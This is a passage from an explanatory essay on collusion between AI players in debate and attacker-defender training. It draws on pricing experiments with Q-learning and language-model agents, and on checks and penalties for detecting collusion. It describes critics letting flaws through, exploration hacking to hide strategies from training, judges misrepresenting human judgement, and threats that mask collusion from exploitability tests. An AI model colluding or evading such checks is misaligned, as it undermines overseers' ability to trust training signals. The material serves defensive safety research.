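Repetition also weakens the earlier result about games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game. In a single round of the bounty game, where the critic gets 5 for catching a bluff, the players average 1/3 and −1/7 at equilibrium. In repeated play, both can average 0.5 if the author always bluffs and the critic accepts three bluffs out of four. The author in effect supplies errors for the critic to catch, and the critic lets enough of them through for the author to gain too. A bounty is therefore safer when the players can't link one episode to the next.

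### Where shared payoffs come from

The most visible source of shared payoffs is a bonus or penalty that both players can influence, such as the penalty for confusing the judge in Kovařík's example. A judge that favors undisputed answers can also create a shared payoff, even without an explicit bonus.

Shared payoffs can also come from the goals the models learn. Suppose that in training, the winning debater always got both a favourable verdict and the judge's written praise. One debater might learn to pursue the verdict and the other the praise. Although their rewards were exact opposites throughout training, both debaters could then be satisfied if the judge ruled for the first and praised the second. The designer can't find this shared payoff by reading the reward function.

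Players with exactly opposite goals can both expect to gain if they have different beliefs. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the verdict depends on how the judge reads an ambiguous phrase. The author thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge will read it the author's way, and the critic thinks that chance is 40%. The author then expects 0.4 and the critic expects 0.2. If each would expect 0 from a clear argument, both prefer to leave the phrase ambiguous. Two copies of one model with the same information would rarely disagree like this, but a separately trained attacker and defender might.

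Finally, links between episodes can create shared payoffs. If the players keep notes about earlier episodes, or can recognise an opponent they have met before, separate games become one repeated game. The players may also share an interest in what happens after training. For example, a developer might keep both models if their debates look productive and retrain both if they don't. Models that cared about whether they were retrained would both gain from debates that looked productive, even though no episode's reward reflects that gain.

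### Short-sighted training

One objection to these worries is that they treat training too much like a person making plans. Most training methods credit an action only with reward from its own episode. At s = 1.5, a critic that usually accepts bluffs will occasionally challenge one and get 1 instead of 0.5, so the update makes challenges more likely. The update does not depend on what the author might do in later episodes. Similarly, short-sighted training on the prisoner's dilemma should produce players that inform on each other.

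This is a good reason to keep episodes separate, but separating them has limits. Short-sighted training still leads towards the single-round equilibrium, where the author bluffs more as s rises. Above s = 2, it teaches the critic to accept everything, because accepting earns more within the same episode. If an episode has many turns, training credits each turn with reward from later turns, so threats within the episode can work.

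The usual reply is that a model may learn goals in training that extend beyond the episode, so a critic might give up reward now for something it wants later. People who raise the objection generally accept this, but see it as part of the wider problem of models learning unintended goals, which no choice of debate payoffs can solve. Still, training with zero-sum rewards discourages a critic from ignoring a winning objection, because it loses reward each time it does so, whereas a large enough shared payoff reinforces the habit.

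### Exploration guarantees

Training can work against a habit only if the model sometimes tries something else. Buhl and colleagues therefore make exploration central to the UK AI Security Institute's safety case for debate. They worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it.

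The safety case requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models are not missing much reward from strategies they haven't tried. This evidence would also count against collusion, because a critic that deliberately ignores a flaw could have earned more in the same episode by pointing it out. The designer only has to show that no such gain remains, without defining scheming or looking for it directly.

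Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to get this evidence:

- train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring
- take many samples from a trusted model and measure how much better the best ones do
- use interpretability methods to judge whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because of poor exploration
- build models that deliberately explore badly, and test whether countermeasures work on them
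- freeze one debater and train the other against it for longer

If the frozen debater's reward barely falls in the last test, that is evidence that it had not been hiding better strategies, and it suggests that its opponent had not been going easy on it.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, which they call a major gap, and that more exploration may not help if the reward function is bad. In the modified game, for example, a critic that accepts a bluff at s = 1.5 earns 0.5 less than it could, and a thorough search would reveal this. At s = 2.5, accepting the bluff loses nothing, so a critic that never objects would pass the same search.

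Buhl and colleagues assume the judge is a model that simulates human judgement, and they also consider the risk that it colludes with the debaters by misrepresenting that judgement. They suggest testing whether the judge is capable of such deception, but are unsure whether this approach would work for a sufficiently capable judge.

### Experiments with pricing

The best evidence that programs can learn to collude comes from markets. Two firms selling similar products earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other. This game is far from zero-sum and resembles the repeated author-critic game with a large s.

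In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each action in each situation. Each program chose from 15 prices and could see both firms' prices from the previous round. The discount factor was 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and nearly all settled into stable behaviour, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

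They measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0% was the profit at the single-round equilibrium and 100% was the profit of a monopoly that controlled both firms. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

High prices alone might mean only that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. This learned punishment was milder than the grim trigger, but it still made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

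Their results also support the objection about short-sighted training. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit measure fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding in the list of prices could account for about 12 of those 16 points. Programs without memory of past prices also gained little. Adding competitors reduced collusion less, with the profit measure at 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

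Language models collude much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two firms in the same kind of market. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and could leave itself written plans. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning that its competitor was a program. They ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the one that repeated the goal of long-run profit brought total profits close to a monopoly's.

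Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' reasons affected their prices. They rewound sessions and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, between the market's competitive price of about 1.47 and its monopoly price of about 1.93.

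Telling a model to be short-sighted may not work as well as training it that way. Fish and colleagues changed one prompt to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. With the instruction, the agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because it drew attention to the future.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result with the open model DeepSeek-R1 by setting the time horizon over which each agent should maximise profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

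| Agents | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient, of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The two studies used different models and different wording, so they don't show which difference mattered. A designer shouldn't assume that an instruction about time horizons will prevent collusion.

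Profits depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026), small models from four providers set prices in markets with four firms. Lee tried 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. On the same profit measure, markets with only Claude reached 79%, those with only Gemini 72% and those with only DeepSeek 24%. Markets with only GPT showed no gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where firms lose too many customers.

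Markets that mixed models were no less collusive on average than markets with a single model, although the market with one firm for each of the four models was less collusive. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices upwards but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and won more customers.

Evidence is also mixed on whether telling models not to collude works. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between language models, but a prompt prohibiting it did not. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

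These experiments don't show that debaters or attackers will collude. Pricing offers large joint gains in every round, and all the agents remembered earlier rounds. The language models also weren't trained on the game, so their restraint came from earlier training. But a debater or critic starts from a similar model and may bring the same restraint to a training game with memory and a shared payoff.

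### Adding up the rewards

The easiest check is to add up everything the players receive in each episode, including bonuses and penalties, and see whether the total varies with their behaviour. In the modified game with s = 1, the total is 2 when the critic accepts a bluff and 0 otherwise. The designer should compare totals across kinds of outcome, because an overall average can hide the difference. In this game, the average total at equilibrium is only 0.5.

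To find a shared payoff, the designer should look for a change in behaviour that would raise both players' average rewards. A varying total isn't proof of one, because doubling the critic's rewards would make the total vary even though the players were still complete opponents. If episodes are linked, the search should include patterns in which the players take turns, as in the bounty game.

This check covers only past outcomes and the rewards the designer has recorded. It can't reveal shared goals the models have learned, or gains they expect because their beliefs differ. A constant total also doesn't show that the contest is useful, as Google DeepMind's debate runs without a word limit illustrate.

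### Measuring exploitability

The next check is exploitability, the players' total gain from switching to best responses. Suppose the author always bluffs and the critic always accepts. The author gets 1 + s and would get 0 by being careful, so it gains nothing by switching. The critic gets s − 1 and would get 1 by challenging, so it gains 2 − s by switching if s is below 2, and nothing otherwise.

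| s | Exploitability with the actual rewards | Exploitability with the original zero-sum payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2 |

Measured with the actual rewards, the collusion looks less serious as s grows, and at s = 2.5 it doesn't show up at all. The designer should therefore also measure exploitability with the game's intended payoffs, leaving out any side-payoffs.

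Threats can also make collusion hard to detect. At s = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the critic gets a total of 5 from accepting every bluff, but only 4 from challenging once and then facing the author's threat, so accepting is a best response to the author's full strategy. Calvano and colleagues found this in practice. In their main example, about half of the sessions ended in an exact equilibrium of the repeated game, and the programs lost on average only 0.2% by not playing a best response. To find such collusion, the designer has to remove the threat, for instance by clearing the players' memories and scoring a single episode.

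For language models, the designer would freeze one player and train a new opponent against it, then repeat with the roles reversed. As noted earlier, this gives only a lower bound. The new opponent may also hold back for the same reason as the original, especially if it starts from the same model. Starting it from a different model, or from one trained to attack this kind of answer, reduces that risk.

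### Changing the opponent

Players that collude depend on each other's cooperation, so the designer can look for collusion by testing each player against opponents from other training runs. In the repeated game at s = 1.5, a colluding author gets 2.5 per round, but the same author would get only 0.56 against a critic that learned to play the single-round equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game doesn't depend on the opponent's cooperation. This test takes less compute than measuring exploitability because it reuses existing models.

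The new opponents have to be different enough from the old ones. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, pairing a language model with a Q-learning program lowered the price rise from 22% to between 2% and 8%, but pairing two language models of different sizes left it at 21%. Fish and colleagues found that two agents with different prompts still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee's mixed markets show that even models from different providers can collude, so getting the same result with a new opponent is weak evidence against collusion.

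This check also misses collusion that the rewards produce in every run. At s = 2.5, each run would train a critic that accepts everything, so swapping critics between runs would change nothing. A large drop in reward can also happen without collusion, because the new opponent may be stronger or may use a style that the player never met in training.

### Comparing verdicts with known answers

The most direct check is for the designer to mix in questions with known answers and count how often the judge accepts a wrong answer. This can detect a failure whether it comes from the rewards, learned goals or a weak judge. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar comparison of human judgements with true answers in fields such as mathematics.

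Small side-payoffs are hard to detect this way. In a single round, increasing s from 0 to 1 raises the share of accepted bluffs only from 22% to 25%. A designer who knew the normal rate was 22% would need about 1,800 test questions for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Collusion in repeated play would be obvious after a few dozen questions, because nearly every answer would be a bluff.

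Buhl and colleagues warn that results in mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify, and that it is unclear how low the error rate needs to be. Players might also behave differently if they recognise the test questions. The designer can't tell from a wrong verdict alone whether the critic is holding back. To check, the designer can give the critic the same answer outside the game and reward it for listing errors. If it finds a flaw that it left out of the debate, collusion becomes more likely. If it doesn't, the critic may just be too weak.

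### Penalties for collusion

A designer could penalise collusion during training instead of looking for it afterwards. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) propose this in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*. Their method, SEPO, subtracts three penalties from a model's ordinary payoff, for being exploitable, for colluding and for harming others. They estimate the collusion penalty by pairing the model with a scripted partner that invites collusion. They tested SEPO on two small language models in five games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, auctions, negotiation and a three-card version of poker.

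Some of SEPO's results are encouraging. In one negotiation game, it raised a Gemma model's average payoff from 6.04 to 10.93 and its combined safety score from −0.32 to 2.19. In the poker game, scripted opponents' advantage over a Qwen model fell from 0.705 to 0 partway through training but rose to 0.847 by the end.

However, these results don't show that the collusion penalty works. The paper reports no separate collusion score and no comparison with a version without the penalty. The poker results can't show this either, because Arumugam and colleagues set the penalty to zero there, reasoning that players can't collude in a zero-sum game.

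The collusion penalty may not have affected training. SEPO trains with GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. Suppose two attempts earn 3 and 1, and both receive a collusion penalty of 0.5. Their rewards become 2.5 and 0.5, but each is still 1 away from the average, so the update is the same as without the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues point out this problem and say they solve it for the exploitability penalty by estimating it separately for each attempt. But they describe the collusion penalty as shared by all attempts against the same opponent, so it cancels.

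The exploitability penalty measures how well a few fixed strategies do against the model, not how well the best possible opponent would do. A model can therefore have a penalty of zero and still be easy for a new opponent to exploit.

Any such penalty also needs a definition of collusion. SEPO uses one scripted partner for each game, and in both negotiation games that partner proposes a fair split. The same strategy appears among the ordinary training partners, with whom the model is supposed to earn a high payoff. A fair split harms nobody in those games, so it's unclear what the model should learn to avoid.

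A designer who controls all the payoffs can give each player half the difference between its own reward and its opponent's, which removes many shared payoffs without requiring a definition of collusion. An accepted bluff then gives the players 1 and −1 instead of 1 + s and −1 + s, and the other payoffs don't change. This restores the original game for any s, even if the designer doesn't know which outcome creates the side-payoff. The method also halves any penalty aimed at one player and gives the other half to its opponent as a reward, so the designer would have to double a length penalty to keep its full effect on the critic. It can't cancel shared goals that the models have already learned.
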